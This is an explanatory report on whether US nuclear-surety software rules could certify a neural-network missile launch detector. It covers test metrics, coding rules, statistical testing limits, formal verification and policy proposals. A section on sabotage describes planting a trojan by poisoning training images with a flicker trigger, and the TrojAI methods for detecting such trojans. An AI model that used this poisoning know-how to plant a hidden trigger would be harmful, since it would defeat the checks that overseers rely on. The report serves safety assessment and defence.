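Test plans must include *accuracy*, *precision* and *recall*, which can differ widely for the same detector. Suppose a detector examines a million bright spots, of which 100 are launches. It finds 99 of the launches and also mistakes 100 other spots for launches. It classifies about 99.99% of the spots correctly (accuracy) and finds 99% of the launches (recall), but only about half of the spots it labels as launches are real ones (precision).

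- Accuracy, the share of all spots it classifies correctly, is 999,899 ÷ 1,000,000, or 99.99 percent.
- Recall, the share of real launches it finds, is 99 ÷ 100, or 99 percent.
- Precision, the share of its launch reports that are correct, is 99 ÷ 199, or about 50 percent.

Half of this detector's reports would be false despite its near-perfect accuracy. The Department of Defense requires programs to choose metrics that suit the mission but sets no general passing scores.

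Testers must also study the people who use the system, including whether operators can predict its behaviour and notice when it goes wrong. This matters for a detector that only advises, because its safety depends on an operator willing to doubt it. Security tests must cover *data poisoning*, in which an attacker tampers with the data used to train or test a model, and *evasion*, in which an attacker disguises an input so that the model produces a wrong result.

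The program manager needs a plan for testing after fielding, with criteria for when to test again. Testers must support ways to detect *data drift* and to return to an earlier version if performance suffers. Data drift is a change in the incoming data that can make a trained model less reliable. For missile warning, drift might come from a new type of rocket or an ageing sensor.

The Department of Defense has since published two guidebooks for testers. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) covers testing during development, and a second guidebook (September 2025) covers autonomous systems. Both advise program offices on good practice but, unlike the manual, are not binding.

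### Directive 3000.09

DoD Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, governs autonomy in weapon systems. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense (2025) still gave the directive its own section in its September guidebook.

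The directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only warns. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. A launch detector reports that a missile is in flight but does not engage targets. The directive could apply if a missile defense weapon used the detector's output to choose and fire at targets automatically, because reviewers would then have to consider the detector as part of that weapon.

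### Machine learning in missile warning today

The public evidence does not establish that the operational system already uses a learned component to help detect launches. Hayes only infers that AI supplements the system. DOT&E's description of Block 20's clutter suppression is also weak evidence, since engineers can suppress clutter with either conventional signal processing or a trained model.

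Official and commercial statements about AI in missile warning can mislead for the same reason. A contractor can truthfully announce that its model finds launches in satellite data even if the model has only processed recordings. The model can also run on live data, as Block 10 did during its trial, while commanders still rely on the older system. Software moves from trial to fielded use when Strategic Command certifies its output for ITW/AA and the operating service accepts the software. No public record of such a certificate for a learned launch detector has been found, but certificates are not routinely published and a classified one could exist.

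### Comparison with nuclear surety

The first row of the table describes NSCCA, the strictest check for nuclear weapon software. The other rows describe the rules for missile warning, as far as they are public. The table omits Directive 3000.09 because it does not apply.

| Rules | Independence | Search for sabotage | Treatment of updates | Numerical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear surety (NSCCA) | A team separate from the developer in management, money and technical work | Required, including examination of the source code | A new independent check when critical software changes | None for software; strict limits for hardware |
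| ITW/AA certification | Strategic Command decides, using operational test results | No public requirement | Certification of changes within or interfacing with ITW/AA | Not public |
| MIL-STD-882E | The program may do its own analysis; an official accepts the remaining risk | Outside its main purpose, which is preventing mishaps | The program reassesses hazards when the system changes | Probability bands for hazards; levels of analysis and testing for software |
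| Cybersecurity authorization | An authorizing official accepts the risk | Checks for weaknesses and intrusion, with no general duty to search all code for sabotage | Monitoring, with a new decision after significant changes | None that applies to false warnings |
| Operational testing | A separate test agency, with DOT&E oversight of major programs | Simulated attacks on the system | New tests for major releases | Thresholds for each program, which do not automatically block acceptance |
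| Joint Staff criteria | The Defense Information Systems Agency analyses compliance | Agencies study takeover and insider threats | The agency reviews existing and planned systems | Not public |
| AI test manual | Testers keep a secret set of test data | Tests for data poisoning and deception | Monitoring, and criteria for testing again | Required metrics, but no general pass marks |

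## A learned launch detector tested against the software criteria

This example assumes that the Air Force's software manual, DAFMAN 91-119, covers missile warning, which it probably does not, and that the Safety Center treats a launch report as a Critical Signal. A contractor submits a small neural network that labels infrared events as "launch" or "no launch". The network and the review are invented, but the rules come from the manual's 2022 text.

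The detector examines a 9-by-9-pixel square around a bright spot in eight successive frames, which gives 648 brightness values. Each of the 64 units in its first layer multiplies every value by a parameter, adds the results and one more parameter, and replaces a negative total with zero. The 32 units in the second layer do the same with the outputs of the first. A final unit combines their outputs into one score, and a positive score means "launch".

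- First layer: 648 × 64 + 64 = 41,536 parameters
- Second layer: 64 × 32 + 32 = 2,080 parameters
- Final unit: 32 + 1 = 33 parameters

Training sets these 43,649 numbers, and they stay fixed in operation. A C program of about a hundred lines can do the arithmetic.

The contractor would have to submit the detector's parameters for review along with those hundred lines of code, because the U.S. Air Force counts data files and external parameters as software if they affect how a weapon system operates. The detector would originate a Critical Signal, so it would need Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), the strictest independent check.

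### Rules about how the program runs

A fixed network can easily meet many of the manual's coding rules because it is an unusually simple program. Bracketed numbers refer to the manual's paragraphs.

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers use Ada, C or C++ (9.2.2) | Pass | The program that runs the network can be in C. Engineers would probably train it in another language, but the training software does not go into operation. |
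| The program has the same memory layout every time it runs (9.2.5) | Pass | The network never changes size, so each number can keep a fixed address. |
| No memory allocation after start-up (8.15.5) and no unlimited recursion (8.15.4) | Pass | The program goes through the same steps for every event. |
| No global variables (8.15.2) | Pass | Programmers can store the parameters as constants in read-only memory. |
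| The system verifies all program files before it runs them (8.5.1) | Pass | A check value can cover the parameter file. |
| No open-source or commercial software without a full review of its source code (8.2.9) | Pass for a purpose-written program | A general machine-learning library would be far larger, and the contractor would have to review all of it. |
| No general-purpose computers in components that affect Critical Signals (9.6.2) | Fail on an ordinary server | The contractor would need dedicated hardware, as for a conventional detector. |

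The ban on self-modifying code (8.4) is not a problem if the detector's parameters stay fixed, but a detector that adjusted them after each confirmed launch would appear to breach it. The contractor could argue that the ban covers only "instructions" and that parameters are just numbers the instructions use. This argument is weak because the Air Force defines software broadly. It also would not help with the rule that allows only certified configurations into operation (8.3.3), since the detector would leave its certified configuration the first time it updated its parameters.

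The limits on non-deterministic execution (8.16.2) apply only to software that cancels Critical Signals or issues Safing Commands, and the detector does neither. However, the developer's coding standards must require deterministic execution for all software that undergoes an independent check (8.2.1.4). A fixed network running on a single processor meets this requirement because the same images always produce the same score.

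A graphics processor could give the same event different scores on different runs, because it adds many numbers at once and the order may vary. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the answer. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer rounds away the 1, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. In the detector, such differences would normally be tiny, but they could change the label of an event whose score is close to zero.

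It is unclear whether the detector meets the rule on data patterns (8.12.2), under which two flipped bits must never turn one valid command or state into another. In the same 32-bit format, the scores 0.8 and −0.8 differ only in the sign bit, so a single flipped bit could turn "no launch" into "launch". The C program can convert the score right after calculating it into a code word that differs from any other valid one by more than two bits, but the reviewers would have to decide whether the score itself already counts as a state.

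### Rules about what reviewers can understand

The software must not contain unused code (8.15.1), and the Air Force prefers as evidence *statement coverage*, a record of which statements the program executes during testing. In a conventional detector, one statement might discard spots that last fewer than three frames, so full coverage requires a test with such a spot. A single event can execute nearly every statement in the network's code, because the same few lines multiply and add for all 96 units in the two layers.

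The detector therefore passes, but the test provides little information. The set of units that produce zero varies from event to event, and 96 units allow up to 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, combinations. A harmful response could depend on a combination that never occurred in testing. The Air Force also recommends *fuzzing*, in which testers feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs. This would cover more combinations, but still only a minute share of them.

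All source code should be intelligible and easy to audit (4.4.3.1). The C program meets this standard, but the parameters do not. If parameter 20,000 is −0.0317, an auditor cannot tell whether −0.0417 would be better, worse or a sign of tampering. In a conventional program, the auditor could ask an engineer why a spot must last for three frames and expect a reason.

The contractor might reply that parameters are data, not source code. That would satisfy the wording, but the audit would then exclude almost everything that determines the detector's behaviour. The natural verdict is that the detector fails, although the manual uses "should" here, not the mandatory "shall".

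Developers must also trace each safety requirement down to the smallest unit of software, typically a function or procedure (8.2.1.1). For example, the detector must not report sunlight on clouds as a launch. In a conventional program, the developer could trace this requirement to a function that rejects slowly fading spots, but the smallest unit in the network is a routine that multiplies and adds, and it serves every requirement equally. A document could formally trace all the requirements to that routine, but the detector would still fail the rule in substance because the trace would tell a reviewer nothing about how the network handles sunlight.

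### Rebuilding the detector

The bit-for-bit comparison at the end of an NSCCA is easy if the team rebuilds the detector from the C program and the parameter file. A match would prove that the delivered detector contains the parameters in the file, but it would not show how the contractor obtained them.

To check that, the team would have to repeat the training, and it is unclear whether the manual requires this. The U.S. Air Force applies its requirements to products of "automatic translation from a design language to an operational format". Training is automatic, but the labelled images it starts from can hardly be called a design language. The Air Force also recommends a reproducible development process (8.2.5), which is a reason to repeat the training but not a requirement to do so.

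The team could reproduce the parameters exactly only if it had:

- the same images and labels, in the same order;
- the same random starting values;
- the same training software and settings;
- processors that add and round in the same way.

A contractor who planned from the start could probably provide all of this for a network this small by training on one processor and recording every step. It would be much harder if the contractor had used many graphics processors or no longer had the original software. Each round of training starts from the results of the previous one, so a rounding difference in an early round can grow. The team might then produce an equally accurate detector in which almost every parameter was different, and they could not tell from the comparison whether rounding or tampering was the cause.

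Even an exact match would not show that the training data was free of tampering, because training twice on the same poisoned images would produce the same poisoned parameters. The team could instead collect its own images, train a second detector and investigate the events on which the two disagreed. The manual does not mention this kind of test, which compares the detectors' behaviour rather than their bits.

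### The search for sabotage

Suppose a saboteur slips 200 images of rocket plumes with an unusual flicker into the training data and labels them "no launch". The finished detector might recognise ordinary plumes but ignore any missile whose exhaust flickered that way. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a *trojan* and the flicker its *trigger*.

In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a program to find trojans in AI models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. In *weight analysis*, investigators look for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. In *trigger inversion*, they work backwards to find an input pattern that sets off the hidden behaviour. Trigger inversion takes much more computing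 but was arguably more successful in the program's competitions.

The launch detector is close to the best case for an investigator looking for a trojan. Weight analysis works best on small models when the investigator has a reference set of clean and trojaned ones, and an NSCCA team could train hundreds of each with little compute. The team could also ask for the training images, since the program office must provide all the data needed to verify the software. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many buyers cannot see how a supplier trained them.

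However, the tools often overfit the examples their developers had used, and they were sensitive to details such as how long a model had trained. Methods that worked on images often failed on text without substantial changes. Infrared sequences would be another new domain, so good results elsewhere would be weak evidence that a tool would work on them. Large networks with simple tasks also gave attackers more room to hide a trojan, which is a reason to keep a yes-or-no launch detector as small as possible.

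Clean models can have what Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans. In one of their examples, a model associates cows with grass because its training pictures nearly always show the two together. If most of the contractor's launch images came from a few desert test sites, the detector might rely on the desert background. Such shortcuts caused false positives throughout the program. An NSCCA team that found one might struggle to tell whether anyone had planted it, but would have to report it either way, because the check also covers unintended actions that could violate nuclear safety.

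Combining tools from several teams worked better on the test data than combining tools from one team, so the Safety Center might want more than one group of investigators. Some trojans may still go undetected. The researchers describe detection as theoretically very difficult when an attacker hides the trigger cryptographically. They also consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because traces of a trojan may remain after a repair.

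An NSCCA team could meet the manual's requirement to actively seek out sabotage in a learned detector (4.6.7). The team must also verify that the system performs only authorized functions "and nothing else" (4.6.4), and TrojAI produced no method that can establish this for a trained network. Reviewers of conventional code can miss sabotage too, but they can at least examine each instruction and ask what it is for.

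### The number of error-free tests

Testing can make up for some of the understanding that reviewers lack. But measuring a very low error rate, such as the one in a million used in the hardware criteria, takes an enormous number of tests.

A short calculation gives the rule of thumb behind the limits for the SBIRS tests. Let *p* be the detector's true error rate and *n* the number of independent trials. The chance of seeing no errors at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on *p* is the rate at which an error-free result would have only a 5 percent chance:

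- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small

Testers need about three million trials without an error to show that the error rate is below one in a million. If they see one error, they need about 4.7 million.

When testing for missed launches, each trial is a real launch. Assume that the satellites see 1,000 a year, counting space rockets, missile tests and missiles fired in wars. At that rate, three million launches would take 3,000 years. In three years, testers could show only that the detector misses fewer than one launch in a thousand.

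False reports are easier to test for because bright spots that are not rockets are common. A detector that examines 10,000 a day would examine three million in 300 days. But at that pace, an error rate of one in a million would mean one false report every 100 days. To show that false reports occur at most once a century, testers would need 300 years of error-free operation, however many spots the detector examined each day.

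These figures assume independent trials. Sunlight glinting off one cloud for ten minutes may produce hundreds of images, but together they are closer to one trial than to hundreds. The limit is also an average over the events in the test, so a detector could detect 3,000 launches of familiar rockets and still miss every missile of a new type.

Testers could simulate three million launches fairly quickly, but an NSCCA team must use data that accurately represents operational use (4.6.12). Recordings of routine launches meet this requirement. It is unclear whether data for a mass attack would, since it can come only from simulation.

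The same arithmetic applies to a conventional detector. But its reviewers can also read its rules and work out what it would do in an untested case, so they depend less on the number of trials.

### Formal verification in 2026

*Formal verification* could cover untested cases by proving mathematically that every input within a given range produces an acceptable output. Suppose a very small detector reports a launch whenever its score, 2*a* − *b* − 0.3, is positive, where *a* can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and *b* anything from 0.1 to 0.3. The score is lowest when *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.3, which gives 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.2. The detector therefore reports a launch for every input in the range.

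Larger networks are harder to verify because simple bounds become too loose. Suppose two units both output the same number *x*, between 0 and 1, and the score is the first output minus the second plus 0.1. The true score is always 0.1, but a program that treats the outputs as unrelated can conclude only that it is between −0.9 and 1.1. If the program splits the range of *x* into 20 pieces, each 0.05 wide, the lower bound in every piece is 0.05, which proves that the score is always positive. With hundreds of inputs, the number of pieces can become unmanageable. The leading tools reduce the work by tracking how quantities depend on one another and splitting the problem only where necessary.

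Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams submitted tools in 2026, and still calls neural network verification an open problem.

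One long-standing set of problems in the contest uses networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, each with 300 units but only five inputs. Early proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The organizers now allow 116 seconds for each proof. They also set problems on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but including a network in the contest does not mean that the tools can prove much about it.

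Proofs about images remain difficult even when engineers train a network to make them easier. Kaulen, one of the organizers, proposed a set of problems based on such networks. The table gives results for the wider of his two network designs, with 1,000 seconds allowed per proof. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. The permitted change is the amount by which every colour value in an image may shift at once.

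| Images | Permitted change | Correct on the original images | Proved correct for every permitted change | Proofs unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

These percentages show that a network can classify many images correctly even when no one can prove that slightly changing an image would leave the answer the same. They do not predict the results of a yes-or-no launch detector, which has a simpler task.

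Proofs could partly repair the detector's failure on tracing. The contractor could write a requirement that making a plume up to 20 percent brighter must never change "launch" to "no launch", and the verification team could try to prove it around each recorded launch. Collins Aerospace contributed similar requirements for networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts to the competition. Such a proof would also rule out any trigger that fell within the permitted changes. But nobody can write down "looks like a rocket" as a range of pixel values, so the most important requirement would still exist only as labelled examples.

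Another approach in the competition attaches an image-generating network to one that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A contractor could attach a plume generator to the launch detector and try to prove results for every combination of inputs such as brightness and heading. The proof would hold for the generator's images, which might differ from real ones.

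The tools also need checking. Ladner and colleagues deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award ten for a right one, and they include some problems with known answers to expose faulty tools. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. The organizers had to specify the software version and processor to make borderline results reproducible, and they acknowledge that such results could differ on other systems. An NSCCA team would therefore need evidence that a proof still holds when the delivered detector rounds its calculations.

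### Retraining

Suppose a country fields a new missile that the detector often misses, and the contractor retrains the network on new images. The C program stays the same, but almost every parameter changes, so the new version would need another NSCCA, not just regression testing.

Under the manual, the U.S. Air Force does not require a new NSATE when a program office changes only constants that set the limits of a test in test equipment (5.1.1.3.8), such as raising the highest acceptable voltage from 28.5 to 29. The contractor might cite this exception, but it is a poor precedent for the detector, because each such constant has one known effect, while the detector's parameters jointly determine every answer.

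Retraining would also reset the test count to zero. Training adjusts the parameters together, so learning to recognise the new missile may change the network's answer for an old one. Testers can quickly replay every recorded launch through the new version, but they cannot count the old version's years of error-free live operation as evidence about the new one unless they can show that the two behave alike. A detector retrained every year would never build up a long operating record.

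### A learned navigation aid

The manual clearly applies to navigation software aboard an aircraft that delivers nuclear weapons. In another invented example, a bomber has a camera and a neural network that estimates the aircraft's position by comparing the ground below with stored images.

The aid would normally need NSATE, so the coding rules would apply and its network would be hard to audit and trace for the same reasons as the launch detector's. But the team would not have to search for a trojan, even though one could make the aid report a false position over a particular landmark.

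The network might be exempt from NSATE under the exception for independent sources, because an inertial system senses the aircraft's own motion and so relies on a different physical phenomenon from a camera. The coding rules cover only software that undergoes NSCCA or NSATE, so a learned aid that qualified for the exception could fly without meeting the rules on auditing and tracing, provided that the program office documented its reasoning.

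Reviewers would then direct most of their scrutiny at the software that combines the two sources. They could read it if programmers wrote it conventionally. The software might compare the two positions and declare the navigation data invalid whenever they differed by more than the inertial system's normal drift could cause.

This protection depends on the sources staying independent. Inertial systems drift, so a designer might use the camera's position estimate to correct the inertial one every few minutes. An error in the network would then enter both sources, and the comparison might no longer detect it. The Safety Center would have to decide whether such a design still qualified for the exception.

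Navigation is also much easier to test than launch detection. A crew can fly over varied ground at any time and compare the network's answers with satellite navigation. For missiles, the hardware criteria limit the chance of a false "guidance good" signal to one in a thousand, and demonstrating that rate would take about 3,000 independent trials without an error. That many trials is feasible, though repeated flights over the same valley would not count as independent.

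### Deviation or isolation

One option for a contractor whose learned component fails some of the rules is to seek a deviation. The U.S. Air Force also advises this when a program office is unsure whether it can comply (2.7), so both the launch detector's failures and its unclear results would lead to deviation requests. The program office may submit the final software only if the software meets every nuclear surety requirement not covered by an approved deviation (8.3.1).

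The manual does not say what evidence would justify a deviation for a component that nobody can audit. The contractor could offer a second, independently trained detector, a search for trojans, a large test record and proofs about small changes. Together these would make a much stronger case than any one alone. The program manager would still have to estimate how likely the shortfall was to cause harm. Even if the detector caught all 3,000 launches in a test, the results would not support a miss rate below one in a thousand.

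The alternative is to isolate the network so that its output cannot create a Critical Signal without passing a conventional check. The network would need its own memory, which separate cores on one chip generally do not provide (3.3.3). A short conventional program would receive the network's label and apply rules that reviewers can read, such as a minimum duration and a physically possible path. That program would need NSCCA. Retraining the isolated network might then need only regression testing, if the Safety Center agreed that the network no longer affected the Critical Signal.

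Isolation suits weapon control better than warning. In weapon control, the conventional check can block a command whenever it is in doubt, and the weapon stays safe. A launch detector can do harm by reporting too much or too little, and no arrangement of two detectors reduces both errors without limit. Suppose the network misses 1 percent of launches and wrongly reports 0.1 percent of other events, while a conventional detector misses 5 percent and wrongly reports 1 percent. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are:

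| When the system reports a launch | Launches missed | Other events wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Only if both detectors agree | 5.95% | 0.001% |
| If either detector reports one | 0.05% | About 1.1% |

Requiring both detectors to agree nearly eliminates false reports but misses more launches than either detector alone. Accepting a report from either one misses fewer launches but produces more false reports. Their errors would probably not be independent, because both detectors would use the same infrared images. Where a radar covers the area, it would be a better check on the network.

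## Proposals to extend certification to missile warning

US laws and policies on AI in nuclear decisions mostly protect the decision to use a weapon. Only some mention the warning that precedes it, and none sets a technical test for launch detectors. The government could extend surety-style certification to missile warning, write a separate standard for it, or keep machine-learning components out of warning systems.

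### Law and policy on AI in nuclear decisions

| Text | Decision to use weapons | Warning | Technical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Covered | Covered, through the word "informing" | None |
| Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defense act | Covered | Named as an opportunity for AI, in a non-binding passage | None |
| Fiscal 2026 defense act | Only through general rules on military AI | The same | Calls for a framework to assess the department's AI models |
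| Senate committee draft for fiscal 2027 | Covered by a ban | Not covered by the ban | Testing criteria, mainly for autonomous weapons |
| Strategic Command testimony, March 2025 | Covered | Covered only in general terms | None |

The posture review's promise of a human in the loop is the broadest because it also covers informing the President. An officer who reads a launch report and passes it on would probably satisfy that promise, no matter how often the reports were wrong.

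Britain and France joined the United States in using similar wording in a 2022 United Nations paper, as Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Later texts were narrower. The State Department included similar wording in the draft of its declaration on military AI but not in the final version. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

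The enacted text, U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, opens with a nonbinding "sense of Congress" that names early warning networks as a place where AI could help. The statement of policy that follows gives examples only from weapon control. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, the advocacy group that helped develop the section, describes it as allowing AI in early warning. Congress did not forbid that use, but the benefit it named was stronger security for the networks, which fits software that looks for intruders better than software that looks for missiles.

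LawAI, a legal research group, highlights a fiscal 2026 requirement for a standardized framework to assess the AI models the department already uses. The requirement might cover a machine-learning launch detector that is in service, though it is not specific to nuclear systems.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its fiscal 2027 draft on June 10, 2026. The draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A launch detector makes no such decision. The draft also contains testing criteria and a repository for failures and near misses, but these mainly concern autonomous weapons. The House passed its own bill by 216 votes to 212 (Defense Daily, *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*). The House committee's version was less specific than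 the Senate's and left more to the Pentagon. No final act has been found.

In Senate testimony in March 2025, General Cotton placed AI under human authority, but that does not specify how many errors the AI may make. *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino 2026) describes a visit to the command's deterrence symposium that summer to discuss AI in NC3 with practitioners. No 2026 statement in which the command sets a test for warning software has been found.

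### Extending surety certification

No published proposal has been found for putting missile warning through the existing nuclear certification process, so the case described here is one an advocate could make.

Software that wrongly reports an attack could contribute to a nuclear war, just as software that wrongly arms a weapon could. The Air Force already has people who know how to examine such software, and it would not have to invent much, because its navigation rules already cover sensors, independent sources and the software that combines them. If the Department of Defense treated a launch report as a Critical Signal, the detection and correlation software would need NSCCA, which includes a search for sabotage. A surety group would study the warning system at least every five years and draft rules for operating it, including rules for testing on live equipment.

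The best support for extending certification to missile warning comes from Shanahan (2026), although he does not propose it. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, he argued that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" rather than from giving it authority over weapons. If he is right, rules that begin at the operator's controls start too late to address those risks.

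The closest published proposal is the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, which predicts that AI's role will grow first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. The framework would involve Strategic Command and the assistant secretary's office that already handles weapon system safety rules. However, a risk assessment does not by itself stop anyone from fielding software.

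A neural network would fail the rules on auditing and tracing, which is a problem for advocates of extending certification to missile warning. If the Air Force extended certification without rewriting those rules, it would have to either exclude learned detectors or admit them only through deviations.

### A separate standard for warning

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose limiting the probability of an accidental launch and leaving the design to the engineers. They borrow the idea from civil nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark in 1986 of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. For AI in nuclear command and control, Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below one in ten million a year.

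To check a system against that limit, analysts would draw an *event tree*, which starts from one fault and follows it through each safeguard that might stop it. Saltini and Pan's example begins with an AI system that hallucinates threat data. With invented numbers, the calculation might run:

- false data about an attack appear once every ten years: 0.1 a year;
- automatic cross-checks fail to correct them: 0.01;
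- operators who check the source data fail to notice: 0.01;
- leaders order a launch: 0.01.

The product is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten million a year, which uses up the whole limit before analysts add any other kind of fault. If the operators look at the same corrupted data as the automatic check, and so miss the error one time in five, the risk rises to 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.01, or two in a million a year, twenty times the limit.

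This approach has two advantages over surety certification. It counts launches that leaders order because of a false warning, which the surety definitions treat as deliberate and authorized. It also does not require anyone to read a network's parameters, so a learned detector would not fail automatically.

The last number in the tree, the probability that a President would order a launch on false information, is the weakest because nobody can measure it. Saltini and Pan accept that the method works poorly for human and organizational factors, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show that a promise of human control guarantees little.

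A certification standard for missile warning would need to limit missed attacks as well as accidental launches, because a detector that never reported anything would meet a limit on accidental launches alone. The European Leadership Network (2025) also calls for thresholds for integrating AI into nuclear command systems.

A comparative test might be easier to apply. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would compare AI error rates with documented human error rates. Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) calls this test hard to validate. For missile warning, the Pentagon could instead require a learned detector to produce no more false alarms and miss no more launches than the conventional software it would replace. Testers could run both on the same recordings, although equal results on routine launches would reveal little about how the detector would perform in a mass attack.

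### Keeping learned components out

No one appears to have published a case for a complete ban on learned components in missile warning. The argument for one would start with the limits of testing, which cannot show that very rare errors are rare enough or that a network has no hidden behaviour. Conventional software already works well. SBIRS reported every real and simulated missile event in its 2012 test periods. A ban would need no new reviewers. The Pentagon could also lift it later, but would find it hard to withdraw a learned detector once crews depended on it.

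In his 2025 article, Shanahan partly supports such proposals. He writes that there may be no better case for the precautionary principle than AI in nuclear operations, and that thorough studies might justify outright prohibitions on some uses. He considers large language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. But he also lists better early warning as a possible benefit of AI.

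*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes what might be lost under a ban. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to filter out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare a plume with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect faulty sensors.

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 support only part of this list. A monitor for faulty sensors would not have helped in November 1979 or June 1980, when the sensors were working correctly. Software that classified objects by speed and altitude might have helped with the falling rocket body at Mount Hebo.

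A ban would also need to define which systems it covers. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes the growing use of AI in "left of launch" systems, which try to predict a launch before it happens. If a ban covered only ITW/AA, a President could still receive a learned system's prediction through intelligence channels, possibly without knowing where it came from. Shanahan would require officials to disclose any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options, and a ban on learned detectors would probably need a similar disclosure rule for the systems it didn't cover.

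### Warning has no safe state

The main objection to extending surety certification to missile warning is that its rules are based on a weapon being able to fail safe by doing nothing. A warning computer has no equivalent safe state, because it may miss an attack if it stays silent or may start a war if it raises a false alarm.

The same problem exists when nothing is broken. Suppose a detector gives every bright spot a score and reports a launch if the score is above a threshold. Scores for launches form a bell curve centred on 8, and scores for other events form one centred on 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The satellites see 1,000 launches and 3.65 million other events a year.

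With a threshold of 5, about 2.9 in ten million other events score too high, which gives 3,650,000 × 0.00000029, or about one false report a year. About 0.135 percent of launches score too low, so the detector misses 1,000 × 0.00135, or 1.35 a year. Moving the threshold changes both numbers:

| Threshold | False reports | Missed launches |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | About 116 a year | One every 32 years |
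| 5 | About 1 a year | About 1.35 a year |
| 6 | One every 280 years | About 23 a year |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 removes about one false report a year and adds about 21 missed launches. The change is worthwhile only if a false report does more than about 20 times as much harm as a missed launch. A safety reviewer has no technical basis for choosing that ratio, which depends on military and political judgement. A rule requiring designers always to favour withholding a report would push them towards the bottom row.

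Only a better detector reduces both false reports and missed launches. If engineers could raise the launch scores to centre on 10, a threshold of 5 would produce the same number of false reports but miss only one launch in about 3,500 years. A certification process that kept a better detector out of service would therefore create a safety risk.

The objection is weaker for a large attack. Even with the threshold at 6, the detector would detect about 98 percent of launches, so an attack with hundreds of missiles would be very unlikely to go undetected unless the detector could not recognise that type of missile at all. US submarines at sea could still retaliate after a missed attack, which is a reason to consider a false alarm the worse error. But if an attack were missed, leaders, bomber crews and everyone else would lose their few minutes of warning.

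Instead of staying silent or raising an alarm, a warning computer that detects a fault could mark its data as invalid, as navigation software does, so that commanders would turn to the radars. NORAD did something similar by voice on June 6, 1980, when it reported that it had no confidence in its displays. This works if another sensor covers the area, but in a crisis commanders might take the sudden loss of a warning system as the first sign of an attack.

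### Adopting only part of surety

The objection counts against the fault rule, but several other surety requirements work equally well without a safe state. The Pentagon could adopt three of them for warning and leave the rest:

- **Independence.** A team with no ties to the developer can test for missed launches and false reports alike. It does not have to know which is worse.
- **Configuration control.** Officials need to know that the version running at Buckley is the version somebody tested. That is true wherever the threshold is set.
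- **The search for sabotage.** An attacker might want a detector to ignore a certain missile or to invent an attack. A verification team would look for both.

No published proposal for this partial adoption has been found. Missile warning already has configuration control boards and operational testers who are independent of the program office, so partial adoption would mainly add an outside examination of the code and parameters and the search for sabotage.

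Extending certification to missile warning might not require new law or a new definition of a nuclear weapon system. Strategic Command already certifies changes to ITW/AA and could make the three requirements a condition of its certificate. The rewrite of Directive 3000.09 that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is a less natural place for them because that directive is about weapons.

### The cost in delay

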